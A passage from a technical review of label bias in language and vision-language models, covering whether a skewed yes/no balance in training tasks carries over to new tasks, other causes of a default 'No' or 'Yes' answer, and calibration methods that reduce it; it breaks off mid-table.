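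They therefore built LRV-Instruction, a set of 400,000 instructions covering 16 kinds of task. GPT-4 wrote the instructions from detailed descriptions of the images. The negative instructions mention objects that are absent, give real objects the wrong attributes, or change facts such as dates and names. In a sample of 500, human experts judged 91% of the instructions appropriate and 85% of the answers acceptable.

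One of their experiments varied the ratio of positive to negative items in training and told the model to answer "Yes" or "No":

| Training items | Correct on positive test items | Correct on negative test items |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | Nearly all | Under 10% |
| Two positive for each negative | 95% | In the 50s |
| Equal numbers | 92% | In the 80s |
| Two negative for each positive | 87% | In the 80s |
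| All negative | 10% | In the 90s |

These results are good evidence that a model learns the label balance of its source task, which is the first part of the carry-over claim. The first and last rows are less useful because those models saw only one answer in training. The middle rows show that a moderate change in balance has a large effect. But the test items came from the same collection as the training items, so the experiment does not show whether the bias would carry over to a different task.

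The model also seems to have learned from the negative items to recognise false descriptions. Going from two positives per negative to equal numbers lowered accuracy on the positive test items by only 3 points and raised it on the negative ones by more than 20. In the bell-curve model, a shift in leaning alone that lowered accuracy on the positive items by 3 points would have left accuracy on the negative items below 70%.

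Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing models on LRV-Instruction and tested them on MME, a separate benchmark of questions about images. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after this training.

| Model | Positive items, before | Positive items, after | Negative items, before | Negative items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4 | 53 | 58 | 54 | 68 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62 | 69 | 55 | 78 |

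This is closer to a test of carry-over, because MME was not part of the training data. Accuracy rose more on the negative items in both models, as we would expect if the bias carries over. It also rose on the positive items, so the training did more than move answers from "Yes" to "No". The new data differed from the old in variety and style as well as balance, and Liu and colleagues credit the gains on positive items to the greater variety of tasks. MiniGPT4 had almost no bias toward either answer on MME before this training.

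The direction of the remaining bias depended on the test. On MME, the fine-tuned mPLUG-Owl did 9 points better on negative items than on positive ones. On HallusionBench, another yes/no test about images, the fine-tuned model got 88% of the "Yes" items right but only 47% of the "No" items. LLaVA 1.5 was much more one-sided on HallusionBench, getting 92% of the "Yes" items and 15% of the "No" items right.

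### Problems with the training-data account

Hu, Tu and Sang (2024), in *Prescribing the Right Remedy*, repeat the claim that mostly affirmative training data makes these models answer "Yes", but their own results complicate it. Across the three parts of POPE, the original mPLUG-Owl averaged 58.43% accuracy and an F1 of 38.43. On a balanced test, those scores imply that it got about 26% of the "Yes" items and about 90% of the "No" items right. The scores that Liu and colleagues reported imply about 85% for "Yes" items and less than 30% for "No" items.

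Both groups tested a version with 7 billion parameters, but one group's scores imply a strong "No" bias and the other's imply a strong "Yes" bias. Different prompts, or different rules for reading the model's answers, may explain this. The training data alone cannot determine whether a model favors "Yes" or "No" on a given test.

Hu and colleagues also compared two balanced training sets, each with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative items about the same images. In one set, GPT-4 had chosen the false details. In the other, the false details were mistakes MiniGPT-4 had made when describing the images. MiniGPT-4 did better on POPE and another benchmark, AMBER, after training on the second set.

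The researchers point out that GPT-4's false details were often too easy. One question was about a giraffe in an indoor scene, which a model can reject without processing the image in detail. Two sources with the same label balance can therefore have different effects, so an experiment on label balance has to keep the difficulty of the negative items fixed. VIGC, a third dataset they tested, was also meant to reduce false descriptions, but MiniGPT-4 still answered "Yes" to 75.1% of AMBER's questions after training on it.

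*SVIT* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a collection of 4.2 million visual instructions, offers a more direct check because it varied the ratio of "Yes" to "No" answers in a training mixture. With 20 "Yes" answers for every "No", the model answered "Yes" 1,393 times and "No" 981 times on MME, where the two answers are equally common. The model therefore leaned toward "Yes" as predicted, but at 59% the lean was far weaker than the skew in the training data. A model that can tell the right answer from most images would lean only weakly even if the whole prior carried over.

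*VaPR* (2025) reports that later models, versions of LLaVA 1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, still favoured "Yes" on NaturalBench, which pairs questions and images to catch models that ignore the picture. Training them to prefer better answers over worse ones made them answer "No" more often than "Yes". *VaPR* attributes this change to better perception and reasoning, but better perception alone should move a model closer to the benchmark's even split, not past it.

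*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) provides some evidence about where in a model such biases arise. Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal representations detected whether an object was present with more than 95% accuracy, but the model's output layer often favoured objects that usually appear together in training images, even when they were absent. This fits the earlier argument that training can bias a model's output layer while the information in its internal representations stays intact, although here the bias was towards object names rather than "Yes".

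*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) calls the support for the training-data account tentative and attributes the "Yes" bias to excess attention to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. Reducing this attention in the model's later layers weakened the "Yes" bias but improved accuracy by only about 1 point on questions with "A" and "B" as answers. Skewed training data could still have caused this attention pattern, so the two accounts are compatible.

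### When a similar task makes things worse

A full test would change the label balance and also vary how similar the tasks are, because the third part of the claim is that similar tasks share more bias. Two studies of accuracy show why task similarity is hard to define.

In *SeqGPT*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained models on one type of task each and tested them on new datasets of every type. For most types, the model trained on the same type did best. Entailment was the exception, and the model trained only on entailment did worst on new entailment datasets.

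Yu and colleagues suggest that entailment datasets differ in how they divide sentence pairs into classes, so the boundary a model learns on one dataset is wrong for another. A label prior carried over from the source task would have a similar effect, since it also moves the boundary between answers. But Yu and colleagues limited the number of training items per label, which should have reduced any large skew. They also used only 48 items from each test dataset split and published no breakdown of the errors by label, so it is unclear whether the model defaulted to one label.

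Bigoulaeva and colleagues improved performance on MNLI by adding QNLI, which seems to conflict with this result, but they added it to a broad mixture of tasks. When a model is trained only on entailment, there are no other tasks to correct a decision boundary that fits just one dataset.

In the second study, *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) measured transfer in both directions. They ran 751 rounds of fine-tuning on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. For their main tests, they generated eight types of task from 110 papers on how the brain controls movement. These types included definitions, multi-hop questions (which require combining several facts) and critiques of a study's methods. Each round used 6,000 training items, divided equally among the chosen types, and left out the target type.

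All the tasks came from the same set of papers, so their subject matter differed little, but there were still large differences in transfer. In the 32-billion-parameter model, replacing an average source task with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points, while replacing it with multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. The two directions of transfer clearly differed in 14 of the 28 pairs of task types for this model and in 13 for Mistral. One direction clearly helped and the other clearly hurt in three pairs for this model and four for Mistral.

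Training on critiques particularly hurt accuracy on multi-hop questions, lowering it by almost 10 points in both large models compared with training on an average source. Training the larger Qwen model on all seven other types raised its multi-hop accuracy only from 20% to 22%, but accuracy reached 34% when Siboni and Rostami dropped critiques and two other types. Choosing source tasks by their measured effect worked better than choosing them by how closely their text resembled the target, and the difference was 3 to 16 points on multi-hop questions and critiques.

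The results depend partly on how the researchers scored the answers. They counted a free-text answer as correct if another model judged it close enough in meaning to a reference answer. When they looked only at one-sentence answers, the two largest improvements from better selection remained, but two others disappeared or reversed. Siboni and Rostami also did not give every source the same number of training items across mixtures of different sizes.

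Most of these tasks have no fixed label words, so label bias cannot explain the main results. But the same asymmetry appears between classification tasks. Krishna and colleagues found that training on Amazon reviews hurt accuracy on Flipkart, while training on Flipkart raised accuracy on Amazon by about 7 points.

Carry-over of a label prior should also be asymmetric, because two tasks with similar representations can have different label balances. A single similarity score for the pair would not capture this asymmetry. If 80% of answer verification labels are "No" and paraphrase labels are balanced, training on verification could bias answers to paraphrase questions, but training on paraphrase should not bias answers to verification questions.

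### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary both the label balance of a source task and its similarity to the target in a model trained on many tasks, though such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Zhao and colleagues varied the balance but not the similarity, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues did the reverse.

The source task could be answer verification, made from five-option questions. Each question would appear once, with one proposed answer. The proposed answer would be right 20% of the time in one version of the dataset, 50% in another and 80% in the third. All three versions would have the same questions, instruction and number of items. To avoid the problems in the Flipkart and image studies, right and wrong options would need to be about equally long, and the wrong options would need to be equally difficult in every version.

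The researchers would add each version to the same mixture of, say, 100 other tasks, with every other yes/no task balanced. They could make verification 1%, 10% or 100% of the training data. The 100% setting would reproduce the single-task studies, and the other two would show how much of the effect remains under ordinary instruction tuning.

The targets should differ in one respect at a time as far as possible:

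| Balanced target task | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Verification of answers to new kinds of question | Whether the leaning reaches the closest possible task |
| Paraphrase, answered "Yes" or "No" | Whether shared words are enough when the skill differs |
| The same paraphrase items, answered "Duplicates" or "Not duplicates" | Whether the leaning depends on the words |
| Verification, answered "Right" or "Wrong" | Whether the skill carries the leaning without the words |
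| Sentiment, answered "positive" or "negative" | Whether training changed answers in general |

The main measurement would be how much the average log-odds of the affirmative answer on each target differ between the 80% and 20% versions. Any leaning that both models share cancels out. By the earlier formula, the difference should be 2.77 × k, so dividing it by 2.77 gives an estimate of k for each target. If k is about the same for every target with "Yes" and "No" as answers and close to zero elsewhere, the leaning is tied to those words. If k is also large for "Right" and "Wrong", the model has probably learned something about checking answers.

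The test items would have to be hard. Suppose k is only 0.1. On the hard paraphrase task from the worked example, where an unbiased model gets 69% right, the two models' rates of answering "Yes" would differ by about 10 points. A test of 1,000 items could detect that easily. On the easier task, where an unbiased model gets 93% right, the difference would be about 1 point, and the same test would probably miss it.

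Each setting would also need several training runs, because a single model can favor one label by chance. Testing three balances at three mixture shares, with five runs of each combination, would take 45 rounds of fine-tuning. Siboni and Rostami report that 24 of their runs on the 32-billion-parameter model took a total of about 22 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor). Larger training mixtures would take longer, but a small model would be enough for a first test.

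## Can a default answer come from something other than the source task?

Most published measurements of label bias come from a single finished model rather than from copies trained on different label balances. If the model answers "No" too often, the label balance of a source task is only one possible cause.

### Three triggers in the prompt

Fei and colleagues sort label biases by the part of the prompt that triggers them:

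- *Vanilla-label bias* is a preference for a label word in any context. One possible cause is how often the word occurs in pretraining text. They cite earlier work in which GPT-3 chose topic names more often if the names were more common.
- *Context-label bias* comes from the material around the input, such as the choice and order of the worked examples.
- *Domain-label bias* comes from the vocabulary of the inputs. Medical notes mostly describe ill people, so ordinary medical words may push a model towards "sick" and away from "healthy", whatever a particular note says.

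To measure domain-label bias, Fei and colleagues give the model random English words, then random words from the dataset, and compare the label probabilities:

domain-label bias = ½ × the sum over all labels of |probability with English words − probability with dataset words|

In the earlier example of GPT-J and hate speech, this bias was about 0.45.

Across 24 datasets, this bias was largest for detection tasks such as hate speech and smallest for entailment. Where it was large, GPT-J rarely did better than random guessing. Adding worked examples did not help. On three sets of tweets, GPT-J's average macro-F1 was 56.0 with no examples, 50.8 with eight and 53.7 with sixteen. But the bias depended on the label words. Renaming the two hate-speech classes "favor" and "against", or "X" and "Y", stopped the vocabulary of the tweets from biasing predictions toward either label.

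GPT-J and the original GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, so carry-over cannot explain their biases. Tuning does not necessarily remove such biases. Correcting for the label prior of an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 still raised its score from 58.5 to 71.9 on the same tweets.

These three types classify label biases by what triggers them, so identifying a bias's type doesn't show where it came from. Carry-over is one possible origin rather than a fourth type. For example, training on a skewed verification task could leave a general preference for the word "No", which would be vanilla-label bias, or it could tie "No" to the phrase "Is the answer", which would be context-label bias.

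A model's default answer can depend heavily on the label words. Yu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a set of maths problems with proposed answers, half of them right, and asked for the verdict in three different pairs of words. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that the model answered "True" about 30% of the time, "Yes" about 45% and "Correct" about 84%, while accuracy stayed between 54% and 57%. A single leaning towards negative verdicts cannot explain this. Each word's prior could have come from pretraining, or from instruction tuning if the source tasks that used "True" and "False" had a different label balance from those that used "Correct" and "Wrong".

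### Attention heads that favour "No"

Yu and colleagues also looked for the bias inside the models. A language model has many *attention heads*, components that pass information from earlier words to later ones. At each position in the text, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the words up to that point. The researchers suspected that some heads give more weight to "No" in the instruction than to "Yes", whatever the question.

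Their prompt begins "You are given a question and you MUST answer Yes or No." The question might be "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" For every position after the instruction, they record how much weight a head puts on the "Yes" and the "No" in that first sentence. The head's *negative attention score* is

the sum over positions of (weight on "Yes" + weight on "No") × log(weight on "No" ÷ weight on "Yes")

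Suppose that at the last position, just before the model answers, one head puts an attention weight of 0.30 on "No" and 0.10 on "Yes". This position adds 0.40 × log(3) = 0.44 to the head's score. A head with weights of 0.03 and 0.01 has the same ratio but adds only 0.04, because it mostly attends to other words. If the first head's weights were swapped, the position would add −0.44. A high total therefore requires a head to attend strongly to the two answer words and to put more weight on "No", which is the wrong answer here.

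Summing the scores of all the heads gives a score for the whole model. Across 1,500 questions, this score rose with the model's confidence in "No", with correlations from 0.36 for Mistral 7B to 0.63 for Gemma 7B. When the researchers also accounted for confidence in "Yes", the relationship remained clear in three of the four models but not in Llama.

The questions covered general knowledge, maths and logic. For each domain, the researchers listed the 100 heads that most consistently favoured "No". The lists overlapped by 74% in Llama and Qwen, 76% in Mistral and 80% in Gemma. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 100 would overlap by about 10%.

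This is good evidence that the same components respond to "No" across tasks with different content, as a bias tied to the word would require. But the prompts also shared an instruction in which "No" came after "Yes". A head that favours the later of two options would also score highly in all three domains. Huang found that position and word can have separate effects, so it would be useful to repeat the measurement with "No or Yes".

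The overlap also cannot show when the heads acquired this preference. Yu and colleagues studied only finished, instruction-tuned models, and they write that the causes of negative bias need further research. If carry-over is the cause, these heads' scores should rise during training on a source task with mostly "No" answers and fall during training on the same task with mostly "Yes" answers.

### When a wrong belief leads to "No"

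A model that verifies answers can say "No" too often even if it has no prior preference for that label. Suppose it works out its own answer to each question and says "Yes" only if the proposed answer matches. If it solves 60% of the questions, it accepts 60% of the correct proposals and rejects nearly all the incorrect ones, since its own mistakes will seldom match the mistake in the proposal. On a balanced test, it then answers "No" about 70% of the time, and its recall is about 40 points lower for "Yes" than for "No".

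Yu and colleagues' results on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require combining several facts, come close to this pattern. The table compares how often three models answered the original questions correctly with how often they accepted proposed answers. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Correct when asked openly | "Yes" to correct proposals | "Yes" to incorrect proposals |
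|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 56% | about 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 42% | about 7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54% | 48% | about 6% |

The fourth model, Gemma, does not fit this pattern. It answered only 14% of the open questions correctly but accepted 53% of the correct proposals. Yu and colleagues note that Gemma often gave overly cautious answers to open questions, so the 14% may understate how many it could answer correctly.

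The averages suggest that lack of knowledge could explain much of the "No" bias on MuSiQue, but the individual questions show that it doesn't explain all of it. Yu and colleagues took the correct proposals that Llama had rejected and checked how it answered the same questions when they were open-ended. It had answered 40% of them incorrectly and called 21% unanswerable, but it had answered the other 39% correctly, so in those cases it rejected an answer that it could produce itself.

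Wrong beliefs played a larger part on maths problems. Llama had itself given a wrong answer to 70% of the problems for which it rejected the correct proposal. But it also accepted about 24% of the incorrect proposals, which a model that carefully compared answers would rarely do. Mistral's maths results look much more like a default answer, because it accepted correct and incorrect proposals at nearly the same rate (16% and about 15%).

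### The same question in two formats

In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) separated wrong beliefs from missing knowledge. They also asked each question in two formats to see whether models prefer the word "No" or the meaning it expresses.

One of their yes/no questions is "Is there a warthog on Broadway?" In the two-option format, the model instead chooses between the statements "There is a warthog on Broadway" and "There is no warthog on Broadway." Choosing the second option means the same as answering "No", but the model does not have to produce that word. For each format, they calculate

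Δ = accuracy on items where "No" is correct − accuracy on items where "Yes" is correct

In the two-option format, "Yes" and "No" stand for the options with the same meaning. The *negative bias score* is half the difference between the two formats:

negative bias score = ½ × (Δ in the yes/no format − Δ in the two-option format)

They tested four models on seven datasets. For each model, they first sorted the questions into those it answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those it gave no answer to. For the short-answer datasets, they asked the original question, let the model reason step by step and allowed it to answer "Unanswerable". For the yes/no datasets, they had the model choose between a statement, its opposite and "I don't know", and kept only items where it made the same choice with the options in three different orders. The table shows averages across the seven datasets,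 and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Δ yes/no, knows the answer | Δ yes/no, believes a wrong answer | Δ yes/no, has no answer | Δ two options, has no answer | Score, has no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.64 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.15 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.27 | −0.16 | 0.21 |

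All four models leaned most towards "No" on yes/no questions when they had no answer of their own. Wrong beliefs cannot explain this, because the models had nothing to compare with the proposed answer. Song and colleagues report that the negative bias score in these cases was above zero in 85.7% of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. That would be 24 combinations, but their detailed results show 23. Four of the five exceptions come from Mistral.

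The score measures a difference between formats, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a strong bias towards "No". Llama has a higher score than Qwen in the table, even though Qwen leaned more heavily towards "No", because Llama leaned towards the affirmative option in the two-option format. On HotpotQA questions that Llama could answer, Δ was only 0.01 in the yes/no format but −0.46 with two options, so nearly all of the resulting score of 0.23 comes from that affirmative preference.

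Song and colleagues also tried a format with "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" as the options. In models other than Mistral, this usually reduced the lean towards "No", even though the options meant the same thing. They conclude that having to output the negative word is a major part of the problem. This fits the earlier argument that a prior can attach to the output word, although a preference for the letter "A" or for the first option could also have contributed.

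### Two explanations for "No" when unsure

Carry-over predicts the missing-knowledge result, because a fixed shift towards "No" changes the answer only when the evidence for "Yes" is weak.

A habit of saying "No" when unsure would produce the same result. People often use "No" to mean "not as far as I know", and a model could learn this from pretraining text or from training that discourages unsupported claims. Song and colleagues give an example of what this habit might look like. They asked GPT-4o whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto. The model had answered the original open question correctly, and it answered "Yes" when it replied immediately. With step-by-step reasoning, it named the author, Matt Cohen, said there was no widely available information that he had attended, and changed its answer to "No".

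When Song and colleagues let models answer "Unanswerable" in the yes/no format, Qwen changed about 94% of its "No" answers in the no-knowledge group to "Unanswerable", but only 30% to 46% of its "Yes" answers. The other three models also changed a larger share of their "No" answers than of their "Yes" answers. Many of these "No" answers evidently did not express a firm belief.

But carry-over would produce the same imbalance. If a fixed shift pushes answers towards "No", the model will answer "Yes" only when the evidence is fairly strong, and its "No" answers will include most of the uncertain cases. An "Unanswerable" option would then replace more of the "No" answers than the "Yes" answers, even if the model did not tend to use "No" to express doubt.

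The probabilities on easy questions would be more informative. A fixed shift lowers the log-odds of "Yes" on every question, even when the evidence is too strong for the answer to change, whereas a habit that applies only under uncertainty should not affect easy questions. Lower log-odds on easy questions would still not prove carry-over, since a fixed shift could come from pretraining. Song and colleagues studied only how models respond to prompts and suggest the link with training as a topic for future work.

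### Opposite questions about the same statement

In surveys, people tend to agree with statements regardless of what they believe, which psychologists call *acquiescence bias*. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether five instruction-tuned models show this bias. The English part of the study used 3,394 questions about legal texts. One version offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

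Braun concludes that, in English, the models have the opposite bias to people and lean towards the word "No", even when this contradicts their other answers. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. The table gives the English results as percentages of the 3,394 questions, and its last column combines the previous two.

| Model | Chose the second option, such as "Void" | "No" to "Do you agree" | "No" to "Do you disagree" | "No" across both |
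|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 33% | 41% | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 58% | 22% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 25% | 47% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 62% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 58% | 43% | 51% |

The "Do you agree" results support Braun's conclusion, since "No" was more common than the matching second option in every model. For "Do you disagree", "No" means that the clause is valid, so it matches the *first* option, but Braun again compares it with the second and finds an increase in four of the five models. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 86% of the time, so if it were consistent it would have answered "No" to 86% of the "disagree" questions, but it did so for only 41%.

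A model that answered consistently and had no preference for either word would answer "No" to half of the two sets combined. Four of the five models answered "No" much less often than that, so by this comparison they leaned towards "Yes". GPT-4o was close to half. The study therefore shows that the models contradict themselves, but not that they default to "No" under both wordings.

Rejection of the statement did increase under both wordings. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 14% of the statements when it had two options, 33% when Braun asked whether it agreed and 59% when Braun asked whether it disagreed. This could be a preference for negative verdicts. It could also be partly an effect of order, because the two-option version always put the affirmative option first, and a preference for the first option would have lowered the rejection rate there.

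### Later training can create or reverse a bias

Comparing a model before and after tuning helps narrow down where a bias comes from. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that chat models changed their moral advice depending on whether the same choice meant answering "yes" or "no", and found no comparable bias in people. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, a chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 had the bias but the pretrained version did not. 404 Media reports that the researchers suspect companies introduce or amplify the bias when they train models to behave well as chatbots.

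This is evidence against pretraining as the only cause, but training a pretrained model to chat involves more than instruction tuning on classification tasks. Developers also train models to give answers that people prefer, and people may prefer caution to agreement. In *VaPR*, this kind of preference training turned a "Yes" bias in vision-language models into a "No" bias. A bias that first appears after chat training could therefore come from rewards for caution, even without a skewed source task.

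Instruction tuning can reduce label bias. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 models and found that instruction-tuned versions usually spread their answers more evenly than base versions, and larger models more evenly than smaller ones. Tuning could still have added a small bias from its source tasks while removing a larger one from pretraining, but comparing models before and after tuning would show only the net improvement.

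Models from the same family can also lean in different directions. Hasan and colleagues tested the six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and found biases of +0.84, +0.53, −0.57, +0.28, −0.39 and −0.17, where positive values favour "Yes". If these models had the same source tasks, the label balance of those tasks cannot by itself determine the direction. The comparison is imperfect because developers may train small and large models differently, and the researchers had to restrict the output format of the 4-billion-parameter model.

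### Labels copied from the prompt

A model can also take labels from another task without being trained on that task. In *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*, Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024) put one worked example from a source task in the prompt, followed by the instruction and input of a different target task. They tried ten source tasks with five targets and chose each example because it was similar in meaning to the target input.

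On average, the example helped, but it sharply lowered accuracy on one target task, which asks whether a sentence of financial news is positive, negative or neutral. LLaMA-2 7B scored 34.1% without an example, 1.4% with an example of labelling each word's part of speech, and 0.4% with an example of labelling names of people and organisations. In one reported case, LLaMA-2 13B answered with a string of part-of-speech codes instead of a sentiment.

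The table shows LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy when it could write anything and when the researchers limited it to the three sentiment labels.

| Example in the prompt | Any output | Only the three labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 36.3% |
| Parts of speech | 1.4% | 50.5% |
| Names | 0.4% | 53.5% |
| Multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA) | 14.6% | 45.9% |
| Film reviews, "positive" or "negative" | 65.0% | 53.1% |

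Limiting the answers eliminated the collapse, and accuracy was then higher than with no example. The word-labelling examples had led the model to use the wrong set of labels but had not damaged its ability to judge sentiment.

Instruction tuning offered only partial protection. The chat version of LLaMA-2 7B scored 79.6% without an example, 43.9% with the part-of-speech example and 12.2% with the names example. GPT-3.5 was more robust, scoring 57.5% without an example, 50.3% with the part-of-speech example and 64.3% with the names example.

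This differs from carry-over because the model's weights never changed. The effect comes from the example in the prompt and should disappear when the example is removed, whereas a prior learned in training should remain. The effect also mostly concerns which labels the model uses, not how often each was correct. The researchers did observe a copying effect closer to a label prior, in which a model repeated the example's answer. In one case, the example and the target were both multiple-choice questions about objects that reflect light. The example's answer was "D", and LLaMA-2 13B wrongly answered "D" to the target as well.

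Many tests of instruction-tuned models put worked examples in the prompt, so a default answer can come from those examples, the source task, or both. A study of carry-over should therefore include a version without examples.

### Telling the causes apart

The table lists a check for each of the other possible causes. Several causes can act at once, so a check may reduce the bias toward a default answer without removing it.

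| Possible cause | Check | If this is the only cause | If carry-over is the only cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for a word from pretraining | Test the same model before instruction tuning | The leaning is already there | The leaning appears only after tuning |
| Vocabulary of the target texts | Replace the input with random words from other subjects | The leaning disappears | The leaning remains |
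| Worked examples in the prompt | Remove them | The leaning disappears | The leaning remains |
| Wrong beliefs | Keep only questions where the model has no answer of its own | The leaning disappears | The leaning is at its strongest |
| Saying "No" when unsure | Train copies on opposite label balances | All copies lean towards "No" equally | The copies lean in opposite directions |

Instruction tuning could also produce a default answer in other ways. For example, a learned preference for cautious answers would also appear only after tuning and would remain when worked examples are removed. The only way to separate carry-over from such effects is to train copies of the model on source-task data with opposite label balances.

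## What reduces the bias, and what fails?

A user can often reduce a model's bias toward a default answer without knowing where the bias came from. The easiest remedies, called calibration here, adjust the model's output probabilities without changing the model. Others change the prompt, retrain part of the model or balance the labels in the training data. Only balancing acts on the source of the carry-over, and researchers have tested it least.

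### Subtracting the label prior

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 a prompt with one negative and one positive film review, followed by "N/A" where a third review should have been. A model with no label prior would be undecided, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their method, *contextual calibration*, divides this leaning out:

corrected score of an answer = P(answer | real input) ÷ P(answer | empty input)

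The model then gives the answer with the highest corrected score. In this case, it would answer "Positive" only if the uncorrected probability of that label were above 61.8%, instead of 50%. In practice, the correction used probabilities averaged over three empty inputs: "N/A", a symbol for a masked word, and no text. In log-odds, the division becomes a subtraction, so the method is meant to remove the second term of the carry-over formula.

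Later methods keep the same idea but estimate the prior from different inputs:

- *Domain-context calibration*, from Fei and colleagues, uses random words from the task's own texts. It draws as many words as an average input contains, repeats this 20 times and averages the probabilities.
- *Batch calibration*, which Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Batch Calibration*, averages the model's scores over real test items without needing their labels.
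- *Leave-one-out calibration*, from Reif and Schwartz, uses the worked examples already in the prompt. It takes out one example at a time and asks the model to answer it with the help of the others. It then averages the probabilities within each label, and averages those results across labels.
- *RBCorr*, from Bhatt and Ivanova, uses about 100 labelled items, with equal numbers for each answer.

RBCorr works with log-probabilities:

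corrected log P(answer) = log P(answer | input) − average log P(answer) over the calibration items

We can apply this correction to the hard paraphrase task from the worked example, with full carry-over from a source where 80% of the answers are "No". On 50 true paraphrases and 50 other pairs, the evidence for and against "Yes" roughly cancels out, so the average log-odds are about −1.39. Subtracting this average moves the cut-off back to zero. The model gets 69% of the true paraphrases right instead of 19%, and 69% of the other pairs instead of 97%. Accuracy rises from 58% to 69%.

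The remaining 31% of errors can't be corrected, because the model can't distinguish those pairs. With 100 pairs, the estimate is typically off by about 0.1, which raises one recall by 3 or 4 points and lowers the other by about as much.

### When the empty input is not empty

Contextual calibration needs no data, but it often fails on answer verification, paraphrase and entailment, the tasks that matter most here. All three compare two texts. When calibration replaces both texts with "N/A", they match, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that this can bias a model towards "entailment".

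In the paraphrase example, suppose the model treats two copies of "N/A" as strong evidence for "Yes", adding 3 to the log-odds of "Yes". With the carried-over shift of −1.39, this empty input then scores +1.61. Subtracting 1.61 from every item's score increases the shift towards "No" from −1.39 to −3. The model would then recognise fewer than 1% of the true paraphrases.

Zhou and colleagues measured the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on 13 tasks, with one worked example per class in the prompt. The table gives some of the results in percent.

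| Task | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, one text) | 93.6 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 81.2 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 82.5 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 63.9 | 65.6 | 53.9 | 71.5 |
| WiC (same word meaning?) | 50.7 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 61.1 |
| Average of all 13 | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 74.4 |

Whether contextual calibration lowers accuracy depends on the model. On the larger PaLM 2-L, it raised QNLI accuracy from 64.7% to 69.7%, though batch calibration raised accuracy to 87.9%.

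Fei and colleagues found that calibrating with "N/A" can fail even when the input is a single text. On sentiment tasks, it gave GPT-J a systematic bias towards the positive class. When the prompt included a task instruction, the instruction-tuned GPT-3 averaged 64.1 on their three sets of tweets without calibration. Contextual calibration lowered this average to 56.7, while domain-context calibration raised it to 68.1.

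Calibration seems especially likely to fail on instruction-tuned models. Across Reif and Schwartz's 279 tasks, contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all, and it made label bias substantially worse in the tuned models. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt had few or no worked examples, but mostly failed for tuned models with eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suggest that these methods fail because the placeholders and random words they use look nothing like the curated inputs the models saw in training. Leave-one-out calibration, which uses real inputs, did much better with eight or sixteen examples, although a considerable gap between classes remained.

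Calibration also hurt T0. When Ye and colleagues calibrated the 3-billion-parameter version with an empty string, its average macro-F1 on seven classification datasets fell from 36.79 to 33.59, and its average accuracy on seven multiple-choice datasets fell from 55.53% to 46.40%. They did not investigate why. In the multiple-choice tasks, the options are mostly whole phrases that change with every item, so calibrating with an empty string may mainly measure how natural each phrase sounds. A model trained with their reversed objective, which avoids predicting label words, scored 44.95 macro-F1 and 66.43% accuracy without calibration.

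### Using real inputs

Calibrating on real inputs solves the "N/A" problem but assumes that the labels are equally common. If a batch contains more "No" items than "Yes" items, a good model should lean towards "No" on average, and batch calibration will treat that as bias. Generative Calibration, a related method, makes the same assumption, and *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) names this as the method's main limitation.

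Subtracting the average log-odds over a batch can make a model much less accurate when one label is more common than the other. On the easier paraphrase task, an unbiased model is right 93% of the time. If 80% of the pairs were not paraphrases, the average log-odds would be −2.7, and subtracting this would push the model towards "Yes" and reduce its accuracy to 78%. RBCorr avoids this by using equal numbers of each label, but someone has to label the items first.

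Bhatt and Ivanova compared three methods on balanced datasets with two worked examples in the prompt. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B. Bias is the distance between the model's answer rates and an even split.

| Dataset | Version | Accuracy before | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr | Bias before | Bias after RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, yes/no | Base | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 | 0.203 | 0.009 |
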